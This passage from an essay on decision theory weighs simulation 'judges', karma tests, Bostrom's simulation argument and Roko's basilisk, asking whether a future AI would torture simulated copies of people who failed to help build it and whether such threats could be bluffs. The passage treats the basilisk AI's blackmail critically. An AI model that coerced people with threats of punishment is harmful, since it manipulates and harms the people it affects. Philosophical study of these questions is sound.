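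The author's better reply is that opposite judges aren't equally likely. Evolution tends to produce creatures that want to avoid misery, so judges who reward cruelty should be rare. Facal's argument that only a cooperative species could build such simulations supports the same conclusion. The commenter objects that beings in a world with a different logic need not have evolved. This objection is a serious problem for karma tests but less serious for Bostrom, because his simulators could be our own descendants.

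Still, a slight difference in probability isn't a comfortable basis for a decision. Suppose there is a 1.1 percent chance that a judge rewards kindness with a thousand happy years, and a 1 percent chance that a judge punishes it with a thousand miserable years. The difference gives kindness an expected value of one happy year. If the probabilities were swapped, the same calculation would favour cruelty, and nobody can estimate them that precisely. With larger rewards, an even smaller difference could outweigh every ordinary reason for acting.

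The objection doesn't affect Neal's chooser, who knows exactly how the Predictor will respond to her choice. Dr. Evil also knows what the Force wants. But the brain race shows that the incentives created by judges with opposite standards can cancel out even when everyone knows those standards.

### Whether a judge would carry out the threat

A judge also needs a reason to punish anyone. By the time Roko's AI exists, people have already refused to donate, and torturing copies of them can't change that. On the causal theory, the AI would only be wasting resources. The Philosophy Defense Force likewise has no reason to punish anyone once the ten minutes are over, unless it wants people to believe its next message.

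Some philosophers and computer scientists defend decision theories on which it can make sense to carry out a threat even when doing so no longer affects anything. Yudkowsky proposed one of these, *timeless decision theory*, partly to explain how two people who reason alike could cooperate when each would gain by betraying the other. If Alice can predict Bob's decision accurately, his decision is connected to what she expected, even though he can't change the past. Bob might therefore do better if he is the kind of program that carries out its threats.

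Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes Roko's argument work, because an AI would gain most by bluffing, so that people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out. People could rule out a bluff only if they knew in great detail how the AI would reason, and he says nobody on Earth knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried to be. He also recommends ignoring all such threats, because a blackmailer has no reason to threaten someone who will never give in. That policy might have protected Dr. Evil if he had adopted it before the Force decided whether to make a duplicate, but once he has received the message from a Force that never misleads anyone, following it could get him tortured.

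Rewards raise the same difficulty, because the simulators could keep the resources they had promised to merciful rulers. Another commenter on the karma-tests post argues that a civilisation that had already made its own AI safe would have no reason to run the tests. The author answers that any group afraid of losing a conflict might want to encourage mercy in the winners, and that people value "divine justice" for its own sake.

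The author's point about justice is the strongest reply to the claim that a judge gains nothing. Courts sometimes punish people because they think the guilty deserve it, whether or not it prevents another crime. Simulators with the same attitude might punish a simulated murderer even though nobody would ever hear about it. They might also fear judges of their own, as Bostrom suggests, but fear of a moral judge could just as easily stop them from creating people to punish.

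The court's judges, who have simulated a million people, can't rule out that a later court is simulating them to see how they treat the villagers. That court might condemn them for letting the simulated villagers be shot, which is a reason to stop each run before the shooting starts. But it might care more about the 200 original victims, and condemn the judges for stopping before they knew who had ordered the massacre.
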